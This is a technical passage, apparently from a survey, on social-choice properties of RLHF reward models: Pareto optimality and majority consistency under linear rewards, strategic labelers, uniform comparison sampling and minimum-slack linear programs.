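Some voters may be indifferent to v, so we add a tiny multiple of u to v. Every voter strictly prefers the new direction, but its dot product with θ is still negative. If two candidates differ by this vector, ranking them by θ reverses a unanimous preference.

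In Example 2, the Bradley-Terry fit lies outside the cone. With a fixed list of candidates, a vector outside the cone can still respect every unanimous pair. One such vector for the original four candidates is (10, 21), which LCPO may return. In Example 1, the cone is the whole plane, because no direction has unanimous support.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists have long known a closely related result. In 1955, John Harsanyi considered how a society should rank lotteries over possible outcomes. A lottery is a list of probabilities, and its expected utility for a person is the dot product of that list with the person's utilities for the outcomes. We can therefore treat lotteries as candidates, their probabilities as features and a person's utilities as a parameter vector.

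Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. He proved that society's utility is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. These assumptions allow negative weights, but if society must also follow unanimous strict preferences, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

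*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to consider only weighted sums when merging people's preferences about an AI system. Harsanyi assumes that society satisfies axioms of rational choice under risk, which make its utility linear, whereas in linear social choice the utility is linear because of how developers build reward models.

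The theorem does not determine the weights. Amartya Sen also objected that utilities of this kind describe people's choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off people are. If so, their sum need not measure total welfare.

### What the ballots leave out

The sum depends on the lengths of the voters' vectors, which can't be determined from the ballots. In Example 2, the raw sum (1, 6) gives a, b, e and c rewards of 800, 700, 4 and 0, so the output is a ≻ b ≻ e ≻ c. If we first scale every vector to length 1, the sum is about (−0.37, 1.90) and the rewards are about 116, 153, 2.6 and 0, so the output is b ≻ a ≻ e ≻ c. Two of the three voters rank a first, so this ranking violates PMC and majority consistency.

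The next table keeps the vectors of voters 1 and 2 at (1, 3) and varies the length of voter 3's vector, which points along (−1, 0).

| Length of voter 3's vector | Output |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | a ≻ b ≻ e ≻ c |
| 2 to 4.94 | b ≻ a ≻ e ≻ c |
| 4.94 to 5 | b ≻ e ≻ a ≻ c |
| 5 to 7.82 | b ≻ e ≻ c ≻ a |
| 7.82 to 8 | e ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a |
| Above 8 | e ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a |

Voter 3 submits the same ballot throughout. Every output ranks e above c, as PO requires, but the outputs otherwise range from the larger group's ballot to voter 3's.

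Fixing all lengths at 1 doesn't make the ballots sufficient, because a ballot doesn't determine a vector's exact direction either. If voter 3's vector were (−2, −3), the ballot would still be e ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a, but the unit-length vectors would add up to about (0.08, 1.07), which ranks a first again. A rule that uses only ballots can't distinguish these two cases.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each participant's vector by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to that person's choices. The length of the fitted vector depends on how consistently the person chooses, so a careful annotator with mild preferences may influence the sum more than a careless one with strong preferences.

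### One comparison per voter

To maximise total welfare, we need only the average of the voters' vectors, not each vector separately. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* shows how to estimate this average by asking each voter a single question. The method rests on three assumptions:

- Every voter's vector has length 1.
- The organiser can sample voters at random and can generate a pair of candidates whose difference vector points in any chosen direction.
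- Voters answer truthfully. The main results also assume that they make no errors, but the paper extends the approach to noisy answers.

The organiser picks a random unit vector q for each voter and shows the voter two candidates that differ in that direction. If the voter prefers the first candidate, the organiser records q, and otherwise the zero vector. The average of these records, divided by a constant that depends only on the number of features, estimates the average of the voters' vectors. With two features, the constant is 1/π.

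The method works because the directions that a voter prefers form a half-circle centred on the voter's vector, or a half-sphere if there are more than two features. When we average these directions, the parts perpendicular to the voter's vector cancel, so the average points along that vector and has the same length for every voter.

Estimating the average to within a distance ε takes on the order of d/ε² voters, regardless of the number of candidates. If no candidate's feature vector is longer than B, the candidate with the highest estimated welfare has an average utility within 2εB of the best candidate's. The paper uses the estimate to choose a single candidate, but because the estimate is a parameter vector, it can also rank all of them.

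"Welfare" here depends on the convention that all vectors have length 1. If the raw vectors in Example 2 measured the voters' true utilities, a would have the highest total, but the method would choose b, because single comparisons give no information about length. The assumption about directions is also hard to meet, since existing datasets contain some directions far more often than others. The paper leaves open what one can learn from a restricted set of comparisons.

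With only one comparison from each voter, we can't tell how unequally voters fare. Suppose half the voters in one electorate have the vector (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), while in another electorate half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). Any comparison on which nobody is indifferent splits both electorates evenly. But a candidate at (1, 0) gives voters in the first electorate utilities of 1 and −1, and everyone in the second a utility of 0.

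Asking each voter two questions distinguishes the two electorates. If the difference vectors are (2, 1) and (2, −1), each voter in the first electorate prefers both directions or neither, while each voter in the second prefers exactly one. Two comparisons per voter therefore reveal how widely utilities vary, and the number of voters required still grows roughly in proportion to d.

An organiser can then penalise inequality, for example by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility. But this score is no longer linear in the features, and it can violate PO. Suppose half the voters have the vector (1, 0) and half have (0.6, 0.8). A candidate at (1, −0.5) gives the two groups utilities of 1 and 0.2, and a candidate at (0.1, 0.05) gives everyone 0.1. If we subtract twice the standard deviation, the scores are −0.2 and 0.1, so the second candidate wins although every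 voter prefers the first.

Estimating finer details of how the voters' vectors are distributed may require enormous samples if each voter answers only two comparisons. One such detail is the fourth moment, which involves products of four weights. With ten features, the part of the paper's upper bound that depends on d is about 4 × 10¹⁴ for two comparisons per voter and 100 for four. Fewer voters may be enough in both cases, since these figures come from an upper bound.

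Alternatively, each voter can answer one graded question, such as whether they strongly prefer the first candidate. The paper treats this as asking whether the utility gap exceeds a threshold, and proves that the answers are enough to recover the whole distribution for almost any threshold between 0 and 1. It gives no sample size because the estimate becomes unstable near certain thresholds.

### Choosing a candidate from rankings alone

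In their paper on distortion, Ge and colleagues measure distortion as the best candidate's total utility divided by the expected total utility of the candidate the rule selects, using whichever utilities fit the rankings and make this ratio largest. They require every candidate's and voter's vector to consist of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and every voter's vector to be a weighted average of the candidates' vectors. Examples 1 and 2 don't fit this setting because they contain negative numbers.

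Their linear stable lotteries rule has a distortion of order √d. It uses each of two lotteries half the time:

- The first lottery ignores the votes. It picks candidates with probabilities that guarantee every voter an expected utility of at least 1/d.
- The second draws a committee of k = √d candidates and picks one member at random. The rule chooses the committee's probabilities so that, for any given candidate, at most n/k of the n voters on average prefer that candidate to the whole committee.

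Let W* be the best candidate's total utility, and let W₁ and W₂ be the expected totals under the first and second lotteries. On average, at most n/k voters prefer the best candidate to every committee member, and each of them loses at most 1. Every other voter has a committee member who is at least as good for them as the best candidate. The committee members' expected combined utility is k·W₂, so k·W₂ is at least W* − n/k.

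The first lottery guarantees that W₁ is at least n/d, so n/k is at most (d/k)·W₁. With k = √d, this gives

√d · (W₁ + W₂) ≥ W*

The rule's expected total is half of W₁ + W₂, so it is at least W*/(2√d). No randomised rule can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

If the rule doesn't know the candidates' vectors, it can't use the first lottery. It can instead draw committees of 2d candidates and always pick a random member, which gives a distortion of at most 4d. With 100 features, the first lottery guarantees only 1/20 of the best total, and the committee rule only 1/400. Rules that don't use chance have a distortion of at least order d², and the best one in the paper achieves order d³.

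All these rules choose one candidate, not a ranking, so none is a linear rank aggregation rule. The worst case may also be unrepresentative. Ge and colleagues use linear programs to compute the best possible guarantee for a given set of ballots. On film ratings and a survey about abortion, this guarantee improved as the number of features grew, although the general bounds get worse with more features.

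### Minorities and majorities

Summing vectors can leave a minority with no effect on the ranking. If 90 voters have the vector (1, 0) and 10 have (−1, 0), the sum is (80, 0), which produces the majority's ballot.

Adding the vectors can also overrule a majority, as in Example 2, where it ranks b above a. With unit-length vectors, voters 1 and 2 each prefer a to b by about 32, while voter 3 prefers b by 100. A utilitarian would accept this result if the numbers measured welfare, but anyone who regards PMC as essential would not.

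One way to protect minorities is to give them more weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare by the expected utility of the model's answers, compared with choosing between the two options at random. They maximise total welfare subject to a floor for each person, such as doing no worse than under random choice. The solution again maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight only for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. When the new sum ties two options, the model may have to choose between them at random to meet a floor exactly, so the result isn't always a strict ranking.

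They tested this with 15 features on data from 2,387 annotators who had compared language model responses. Maximising total welfare without floors left some annotators worse off than random choice would have. Floors removed this harm but lowered average welfare, mainly because meeting the floors of a few annotators reduced it so much.

### Exaggerated reports

Voters who know that an organiser will add up their vectors have a reason to exaggerate. In the table above, voter 3 can make the output match their own ballot by reporting a vector more than eight times its true length.

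Scaling every vector to length 1 prevents this, but voters can still misreport direction. Suppose the candidates are p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 10), two voters have the vector (1, 0), and a third has (−1, 0). If all three report honestly, the sum is (1, 0) and p ranks first. If the third voter reports (0, 1) instead, the sum becomes (2, 1), and q wins by 10 to 2. The third voter gains, because q gives them a utility of 0 and p gives them −1. Total welfare falls from 1 to 0 because the third voter overstated the second feature, which none of the three cares about.

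Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prove that one strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare that an existing method would otherwise achieve. They also prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method (one where nobody can ever gain by misreporting) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

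Their alternative is to estimate each labeler's vector and take the median of each weight instead of the sum. A median limits how far one extreme report can move the result. If the system can adjust each feature independently of the others, the amount a labeler can gain by lying shrinks as each labeler answers more comparisons. For total welfare to approach its maximum, the number of labelers must also grow, and the number of comparisons per labeler must grow faster than the square of the number of labelers.

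With few voters, however, the median can violate PO. Suppose three voters have the vectors (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Each gives a reward of 1 to a candidate at (1, 1, 1) and 0 to a candidate at (0, 0, 0), so all three prefer the first. The median vector is (−1, −1, −1), which gives the first candidate a reward of −3 and ranks it below the second.

Another approach is to pick a voter at random for each comparison and follow their preference. No voter gains by lying, because a false answer can only raise the chance that the option they like less is chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives every voter the same expected utility as this lottery if voters answer without error, the system faces the same comparisons in use as in training, and it chooses each option with its fitted probability. The result no longer applies if later training pushes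 the system towards the highest reward.

The fitted model matches the lottery only in total, not on each comparison. In Example 2, the lottery always chooses e over c, while the fitted model does so slightly less than half the time. The lottery can also lose almost all the available welfare when a small group has strong preferences and a large majority weakly disagrees. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses.

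These incentives to misreport don't arise when the voters are principles, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's setting, because principles have no interests of their own. The developer then sets the weights directly and must decide, for example, how much honesty should count relative to helpfulness.

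## Keeping the loss but changing the reward model or the data

Adding up the voters' vectors respects every unanimous preference, but the developer must know or estimate those vectors. Most developers already train reward models by minimising a loss and would rather adjust that procedure than replace it. Ge and colleagues proved that a wide range of losses can violate both PO and PMC when rewards are linear. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and the linear voters, and ask whether a more flexible reward model or better-chosen comparisons would prevent these violations.

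### Polynomial rewards

If candidates have two features, x and y, a quadratic reward can also use x², xy and y², so it can produce many rankings that a linear reward can't. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that no fixed degree is high enough to guarantee PO or PMC. For polynomials of degree at most k, their counterexample has three voters and k(k + 1) + 2 candidates in the plane, which is 4 candidates for linear rewards, 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree 10. The proof covers the logistic and exponential losses, and any other loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie.

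In the quadratic case, voters 1 and 2 have the vector (1, 0), so they care only about x. Voter 3 has the vector (0, 1) and cares only about y. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the eight candidates are:

- c₁ = (0, 0) and a near-copy, c₀ = (δ, δ), where δ is a small positive number
- c₂, c₃ and c₄ at (r + 1, −2r − 1), for r ≈ 0.27, 0.44 and 0.62
- c₅, c₆ and c₇ at (r + 2, −2r − 2), for r ≈ 0.79, 0.97 and 1.16

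All three voters prefer c₀ to c₁, because c₀ has more of both features. They disagree about all the other pairs, since x rises and y falls along the rest of the list.

Suppose first that δ is 0, so that c₀ and c₁ coincide. If the candidates could take any rewards, the loss would be lowest when c₀ and c₁ have reward 0 and each of the others has reward r. The function −x − y gives exactly these rewards, and no other quadratic does. If two quadratics both give these rewards, their difference is zero at three points on each of the lines 2x + y = 1 and 2x + y = 2. A quadratic with three zeros on a line is zero along the whole line, so the difference must be a multiple of (2x + y − 1)(2x + y − 2). But the difference is also zero at the origin, where this product equals 2, so the multiple is 0 and the two quadratics are the same.

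The best quadratic is therefore the linear function −x − y. By Berge's maximum theorem, the best quadratic changes only slightly when δ is small and positive, so near the origin the reward still falls as x and y rise. The fitted reward ranks c₀ below c₁, although all three voters prefer c₀. It also violates PMC, because the majority ranking is the one voters 1 and 2 submitted, and the reward x produces that ranking.

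The fit in effect substitutes low y for high x. Among the disputed candidates, y falls faster than x rises, so −x − y orders them as the majority wants. The substitution fails only for c₀ and c₁, which are too close together to affect the loss much.

Each polynomial degree needs its own counterexample because, for any m candidates with different features, polynomials of degree m − 1 can assign them any rewards. The Bradley-Terry fit then follows the Borda order and satisfies PO, though not PMC. This guarantee covers only the candidates in the data, and a polynomial flexible enough to fit them all can vary erratically elsewhere.

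### Small neural networks

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. Such a network adds up k units, each of which computes a linear function of the features and replaces negative values with zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU):

r(x, y) = β + Σ αᵢ · max(0, aᵢx + bᵢy + ηᵢ)

For every width k of at least 2, there is a finite limit W such that the fit can violate PO when all parameters lie between −W and W. Three voters and two features are again enough. The number of candidates grows roughly as k³, starting from 27 for k = 2.

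Each unit bends the reward along one line. The k lines divide the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions, and the reward is linear within each region. Most candidates lie in k parallel strips, and the ideal rewards have a different slope in each strip. Each strip holds three times as many candidates as there can be regions, so at least three of them share a region, and their rewards determine the slope there. To produce all k slopes, the network has to place its bends between the strips. This leaves none near the unanimous pair, where the reward slopes the wrong way.

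The theorem is stated only for PO, but its example also violates PMC, because the larger group's ballot is the majority ranking and the network can produce it. The limit W ensures that a best network exists. The example also works with any larger finite limit if the two candidates in the unanimous pair are close enough together.

Real reward models have many layers. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that PO can also fail for networks of any fixed depth and width on top of a frozen embedding, and for transformers of any fixed size.

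### Unanimity in every direction

The alternative is to keep linear rewards and change the comparisons. When voters are linear, the direction of a difference vector determines which of them prefer the first candidate, and its length affects only the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy therefore state their stronger version of PO, which also covers comparisons missing from the data, in terms of directions. If every voter's vector has a positive dot product with a given direction, θ must too. As explained earlier, the parameter vectors with this property are, up to borderline cases, the non-negative weighted sums of the voters' vectors. The Bradley-Terry fit in Example 2 does not have this property.

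### Why uniform comparisons restore PO

Suppose the comparisons cover all directions equally and every difference vector has length 1. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that any θ with the lowest total loss then satisfies PO in every direction, under two conditions:

- The loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie.
- At least two voters' vectors point in different directions.

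The second condition ensures that a best θ exists. If all the vectors pointed the same way, a longer θ in that direction would always lower the logistic loss.

The first step of the proof is to show that turning θ towards a voter's vector lowers that voter's loss. The data distribution is rotationally symmetric, so for a θ of fixed length, the loss depends only on the angle between θ and the voter's vector. With two features, the directions that the voter prefers form a half-circle, and turning θ towards the voter's vector has the same effect as turning this half-circle towards θ. The half-circle loses some directions whose inner product with θ is negative and gains their opposites, whose inner product is positive. Each exchange replaces a loss of ℓ(t) with the smaller loss ℓ(−t) for some positive t, so the total loss falls.

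Now suppose that all voters prefer a direction u of length 1, but θ · u is negative. We can rotate θ towards u until it reaches its mirror image:

θ′ = θ − 2(θ · u)u

This vector has the same length as θ. Its dot product with voter i's vector θᵢ is

θ′ · θᵢ = θ · θᵢ − 2(θ · u)(u · θᵢ)

Since θ · u is negative and u · θᵢ is positive, the dot product has increased, so θ′ is closer to every voter's vector. Every voter's loss is lower, so θ can't have been the best choice. If θ · u is 0, a slight change to u makes it negative while all voters still prefer u. The all-zero vector isn't optimal either, because a small step towards u lowers every voter's loss.

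For the logistic loss, we can work out the direction of θ from the gradient. For each direction x that a voter prefers, the voter contributes (1 − σ(θ · x)) · x to the negative gradient, which is the sum of ½x and (½ − σ(θ · x)) · x.

As in the method that asks each voter a single question, the first part averages to a vector that points in the same direction as the voter's vector and has the same length for every voter. The second part is the same for x and −x, so its average over any half-circle equals its average over the full circle, which points directly opposite θ. The pulls therefore cancel only if θ points in the same direction as the sum of the voters' vectors, each scaled to length 1.

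Uniform Bradley-Terry training therefore gives the same ranking as adding up unit-length vectors, but the developer doesn't need to know the vectors. In Example 2, that ranking is b ≻ a ≻ e ≻ c, which puts e above c, as all three voters want.

### When lengths depend on direction

The theorem still holds if comparison lengths vary at random within some bound, as long as they vary in the same way for every direction and every voter. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that PO can fail if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others, even if all directions are equally common. They report that they used the language model GPT-6 to complete this proof and then verified it themselves.

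In their example, the length of a comparison is the distance from the centre to the edge of an ellipse that is slightly taller than it is wide. Just over half the voters have a vector at 45°, and the others point almost exactly the opposite way. Because vertical comparisons are longer, a smaller weight on the second feature produces the same reward gap. The fitted θ therefore tilts from 45° towards the horizontal and falls outside the range of weighted sums.

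If the ellipse is 10% taller than wide, the voters split 51% to 49%, and the two groups' vectors are 0.006° short of opposite, then θ lies about 0.8° outside that range. The violation is small because the two groups agree only on directions within an arc of 0.006°, but it proves that uniform directions alone don't guarantee PO.

### PMC still fails

PMC requires θ to agree with the strict majority of voters in every direction, whenever some vector can. Suppose more than half of the voters have the vector (1, 0) and the rest have (0, 1). PMC then requires θ to point exactly along (1, 0), because a vector pointing any other way contradicts the majority in some direction. The table compares this requirement with the Bradley-Terry fit on uniform data.

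| Share of voters with (1, 0) | Direction PMC requires | Direction of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 90° | 46° |
| 51% | 0° | 44° |
| 60% | 0° | 34° |
| 90% | 0° | 6° |

Hollender and Kraiczy prove the failure for any strictly convex loss that meets the earlier conditions. When the groups are equal, the best θ lies halfway between their vectors by symmetry. Because θ moves continuously as the groups' shares change, it can't jump to the majority's vector when one group passes half. In the abstract of an earlier version, they wrote that uniform data recovers "the axiomatic guarantees". In the later version, they prove this for PO and disprove it for PMC.

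### Should the majority decide everything?

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable here. If two voters in a hundred change sides, the output that PMC requires can turn by 90°. A compromise that shifts gradually with the share of voters on each side would suit many applications better.

They point to Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), who make the same case for ordinary rankings in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*. Suppose a user of a hotel website wants results sorted 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location. The Kemeny rule returns the price ranking unchanged, since price has more than half the weight. The squared Kemeny rule instead squares the number of disagreements with each input ranking before adding them up. John Kemeny proposed both rules in 1959, but the squared version attracted little attention, partly because it doesn't follow the majority.

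Squaring penalizes one large disagreement more than several small ones, so the output moves towards the average of the ballots. For six hotels in New Haven, the rankings by price and by user score disagreed on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the squared rule agreed with price on seven of those pairs and with user score on three. Lederer and colleagues prove that the rule is proportional in this sense, up to rounding, when there are two different ballots. The guarantee is weaker with more than two different ballots. In the worst case with six candidates, the output can be the exact reverse of a ballot with about 17% of the weight.

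There are also good reasons to follow the majority. If voters are noisy observers of one correct ranking, the Kemeny rule gives the most probable ranking under a standard model of their errors, and a compromise with the minority would discard evidence. Lederer and colleagues consider majority rule desirable in that setting and in elections. They also show that voters can manipulate the squared rule, which fails a weak form of strategyproofness that the Kemeny rule satisfies. PMC therefore suits people who judge a question of fact or share a right to decide by majority, but it suits weighted principles poorly, because a principle with 49% of the weight could have no influence on the ranking.

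The squared rule can't directly replace the others in a linear model, because its output may be unreachable. Restricted to reachable rankings, it works well in Example 2, where the two different ballots disagree on five pairs. It outputs b ≻ e ≻ a ≻ c, which agrees with the larger group on three of those pairs and keeps e above c. But in the 20-candidate example for the linear Kemeny rule, the restricted rule also reverses the unanimous pair. Its output disagrees with each of the six voters on 4 pairs, for a squared total of 96, while the total for any voter's own ballot is 180.

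### From the theorem to a real dataset

The easiest step is to divide each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. This makes all lengths equal in any dataset and doesn't change any linear voter's preferences. In Example 2, the Bradley-Terry fit is then about (−0.40, 2.03) and ranks b ≻ a ≻ e ≻ c. This corrects the unanimous pair but puts b above a, against the majority.

But equal lengths don't guarantee PO. If each of the five disputed pairs appeared ten times as often as the pair e and c, the fit on normalised vectors would again rank c above e.

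Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) find in *When Distance Distracts* that long difference vectors dominate the training of real reward models, as in Example 2. Pairs that differ in one small but decisive mistake, as often happens with code or mathematics, therefore have little influence. Their related method, NormBT, weights each comparison in inverse proportion to the length of its difference vector. They tested it on two language models with about 2 and 3 billion parameters, each trained on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. Performance improved throughout, with gains of over 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

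These tests measured how well the models judged responses, not whether they satisfied PO. Unlike normalising the vectors, NormBT leaves the reward gap inside the loss unchanged. In the ellipse example, weighting by inverse length would move θ further outside the permitted range, from about 0.8° to 1.2°, while normalising the vectors would bring θ back inside.

The next step is to look for directions that the data cover too often or too rarely. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the normalised difference vectors vary most. Uniform comparisons give every component an equal share of the variation, but non-uniform comparisons can too. Suppose half the comparisons are horizontal and half are vertical, all of length 1, and three voters have the vectors (1, 10), (1, 10) and (−1, −1). Each component then has a share of 50%. Two of the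 three voters prefer a higher value of each feature, so the fit is (0.69, 0.69). It ranks a candidate at (−5, 1) below one at (0, 0), although all three voters prefer the candidate at (−5, 1).

A developer who finds an imbalance can give more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collect more of them. Reweighting can't help with directions that are missing from the data. Nasipuri and colleagues object that the theorem requires control over how comparisons are sampled, and they take the existing comparisons as given. A developer can choose which responses people compare, but may not be able to find two responses whose embeddings differ in a particular direction.

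The meaning of "uniform" is also unclear, because it depends on the units of the features. If we divide the first feature in Example 2 by 10 and multiply the voters' weights on it by 10, nobody's preferences change. But the vectors' relative lengths do, so scaling them to length 1 has a different effect, and uniform Bradley-Terry training ranks a above b instead of below. PO holds in both cases, but the choice of units affects how the fit resolves disagreements. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding has a natural scale for this purpose.

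Normalising lengths is exact for any dataset, but nobody has proved how many comparisons random sampling, reweighting or targeted collection need to achieve PO. The theorem assumes a continuous spread of directions, and Hollender and Kraiczy suggest deriving explicit sampling bounds as a next step.

An exact guarantee may be impossible when there are few voters and many features. With three principles and 768 features, the weighted sums of the voters' vectors lie in a three-dimensional subspace of the parameter space, and almost any sampling error moves θ out of it. The fitted θ then reverses a unanimous preference in some direction, though only where that preference is weak relative to the length of the difference vector. A guarantee for finite data would have to exclude such weak preferences.

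## Allowing small departures from linearity

Choosing comparisons well can restore PO, but no choice of comparisons lets a linear model put d last in Example 1. Nasipuri and colleagues make this possible by adding a separate correction, which they call slack, to each candidate's linear reward:

r(c) = θ · x_c + ε_c

This amounts to giving each candidate a feature that no other candidate has, with weight ε_c. Slack can produce any ranking even when θ = 0, so the aim is to use as little slack as possible.

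### The minimum-slack program

Let P be the list of pairs (a, b) for which the reward must rank a above b. If the majorities form no cycle, P contains every majority pair, including the unanimous ones. The program is:

- minimise |ε₁| + |ε₂| + … + |ε_m|
- subject to θ · (x_a − x_b) + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η for every pair (a, b) in P
- and −1 ≤ θ_j ≤ 1 for every feature j

The margin η is a fixed positive number. This is a single linear program, and unlike LCPO it always has a solution.

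Nasipuri and colleagues bound the weights because otherwise, if some θ orders every pair in P correctly, a long enough multiple of it would meet every margin without slack. In Example 1, no such θ exists, and the total slack is at least 2η however long θ is. The bound also gives η a fixed scale. Without it, halving η would halve the best θ and every slack, so the size of the margin would be arbitrary.

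### How much slack puts d last

In Example 1, the majority ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. The constraints for neighbouring candidates are:

- θ₁ − θ₂ + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η
- θ₁ + 2θ₂ + ε_b − ε_c ≥ η
- −θ₁ − θ₂ + ε_c − ε_d ≥ η

Multiplying them by 1, 2 and 3, the weights that proved this ranking unreachable, and adding them up eliminates θ:

ε_a + ε_b + ε_c − 3ε_d ≥ 6η

Lowering d counts three times as much as raising another candidate, so the cheapest solution is ε_d = −2η with no other slack. All three constraints must then hold exactly, which gives θ = (η, 0). With η = 0.5, the rewards are:

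| Candidate | Linear reward | Slack | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| d | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Other parameter vectors need more slack. For example, θ = (1, 0.5), which points in voter 2's direction, gives a, b, c and d linear rewards of 1, 0.5, −1.5 and 0. Putting d last by the same margin then requires a total slack of 2.

### Breaking majority cycles

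If the majorities form a cycle, no reward can be consistent with all of them. One option is to drop every majority pair that isn't unanimous, but then a cycle among three other candidates can keep a Condorcet winner out of first place. Nasipuri and colleagues instead order the candidates by their number of defeats, fewest first, and drop only the majority pairs that contradict this order. The remaining pairs all agree with this order, so they can't form a cycle.

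This never drops a unanimous pair, because if every voter ranks one candidate above another, the first has fewer defeats than the second. The same argument shows that Copeland satisfies PO.

With the earlier three ballots, w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z, x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w and y ≻ z ≻ w ≻ x, candidates x and y have one defeat each, and w and z have two. If ties go to the earlier letter, the order is x, y, w, z, which contradicts the majorities for w over x and z over w. The program drops those two pairs and keeps y over z, on which all three voters agree. If z were placed ahead of w instead, the program would drop only w over x.

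Finding the smallest set of pairs to drop is NP-hard. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that if no pair is tied, ordering candidates by defeats drops at most five times as many pairs as necessary. They also construct examples where the ratio comes arbitrarily close to five, however one breaks ties between candidates.

Nasipuri and colleagues mention that one can also weight each defeat by its size. This produces the Borda order, which also keeps the unanimous pairs. But the Borda order doesn't always put a Condorcet winner first, so the weighted version could drop one of that candidate's victories.

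### Which properties follow

With unweighted defeats, the reward including slack satisfies PO, PMC and majority consistency, and it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it comes first in the order and keeps all its victories. These results hold even when the ballots aren't reachable. The reward also satisfies the stricter form of PMC, which no linear rule can satisfy.

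We learn little about θ from these guarantees, because θ = 0 with enough slack also satisfies them. With an odd number of voters and no cycle, P determines the whole ranking before the program runs. The features then affect only how much of that ranking θ can explain and how much requires slack.

### Bounds on the total slack

With m candidates, a total slack of η⌊m²/4⌋ is always enough for the program, where the brackets mean rounding down, because we can set θ = 0 and space the slacks η apart, centered on zero, in an order that respects P. For four candidates, the slacks are 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, whose absolute values sum to 4η. Example 1 needs a total slack of 2η, half that amount.

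Nasipuri and colleagues show that the bound can't be much lower by placing all the candidates on a sphere of radius η/(4√d) and having every voter submit the same ranking. With weights between −1 and 1, θ can separate any two candidates by at most η/2. At least η/2 of slack is therefore needed between each candidate and the next, so the total slack is at least half the upper bound. Shrinking the sphere brings this total as close to the full bound as we like.

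In these instances, slack can be necessary only because the features are small compared with η. With two features, for example, we could place the candidates along a half-circle in the order of the shared ballot. A linear model could then produce that ballot exactly, but the program would still use nearly the maximum slack. Nasipuri and colleagues observe that the total slack stays below a constant when η is at most about 1/m². This also reflects the choice of units, since a smaller margin makes every slack smaller.

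### What zero slack certifies

If the program finds a solution with zero slack, θ alone orders every pair in P correctly, so a linear model can satisfy all of them. The converse does not always hold. Because θ is bounded, the program may need slack even when a linear model can satisfy P. Each permitted θ has a smallest gap over the pairs in P, and Nasipuri and colleagues define the best attainable margin as the largest of these smallest gaps. When a linear model can satisfy P, the slack is zero if and only if η is no larger than this margin.

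In Example 2, the majority ranking a ≻ b ≻ e ≻ c is reachable. The two smallest gaps are 100θ₁, between a and b, and θ₂ − 2θ₁, between e and c. With θ₂ at its limit of 1, they are equal when θ₁ = 1/102, so the best attainable margin is about 0.98. The program therefore needs no slack when η = 0.9 but a total of 0.02 when η = 1, even though the ranking is still reachable. A developer who wants to know whether P is reachable should run the program without the bound on θ, because the slack is then zero exactly when P is reachable.

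### Scoring new candidates

A new candidate has a feature vector but no slack. In the solution for Example 1 above, d has a total reward of −1 and comes last. If a near-copy of d arrives at (0, 0.1), its reward is 0, level with b and above c, because it doesn't have the slack that lowered d's reward.

Nasipuri and colleagues accept that, in practice, a developer would deploy θ alone. In Example 1, θ ties b with d and ranks d above c. None of the guarantees for the full reward apply to θ.

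Dropping the slack after solving the minimum-slack program can leave a ranking that contradicts every voter on some pair. This can happen in the five-candidate instance used earlier to show why majority results aren't enough. Its majority ranking is o ≻ q₁ ≻ q₂ ≻ q₃ ≻ q₄, where o is the average of the other four. The program gives θ = (1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η) and raises o's score by 2.5η, which puts o first. Without that slack, the ranking is q₁ ≻ q₂ ≻ o ≻ q₃ ≻ q₄. If the three voters submit the ballots B₂, B₃ and B₄, they all prefer o to q₁, but this ranking puts q₁ above o.

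### Penalising the mistakes of θ

To get a better θ, Nasipuri and colleagues add a penalty to the objective and keep the same constraints:

minimise Σ |ε_c| + λ Σ max(0, η − θ · (x_a − x_b))

The second sum runs over the pairs in P, and each term is the shortfall, the amount by which the linear gap falls below η. λ sets the weight of the shortfalls relative to the slack. Raising λ never increases the total shortfall but may increase the slack, which stays below (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the length of the longest difference vector in P. When the candidates lie on the tiny sphere, this bound is within a factor of 3 of the slack required.

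The penalty is a hinge loss on majority results, so it is closely related to the majority-label loss of Ge and colleagues. Their impossibility theorem also applies to θ here if majority results alone determine P. In the five-candidate instance, for any λ, the program returns the same θ for all four possible profiles, and in at least one profile that θ contradicts all the voters on some pair. A larger penalty for unanimous pairs would take unanimity into account, but Nasipuri and colleagues don't test one.

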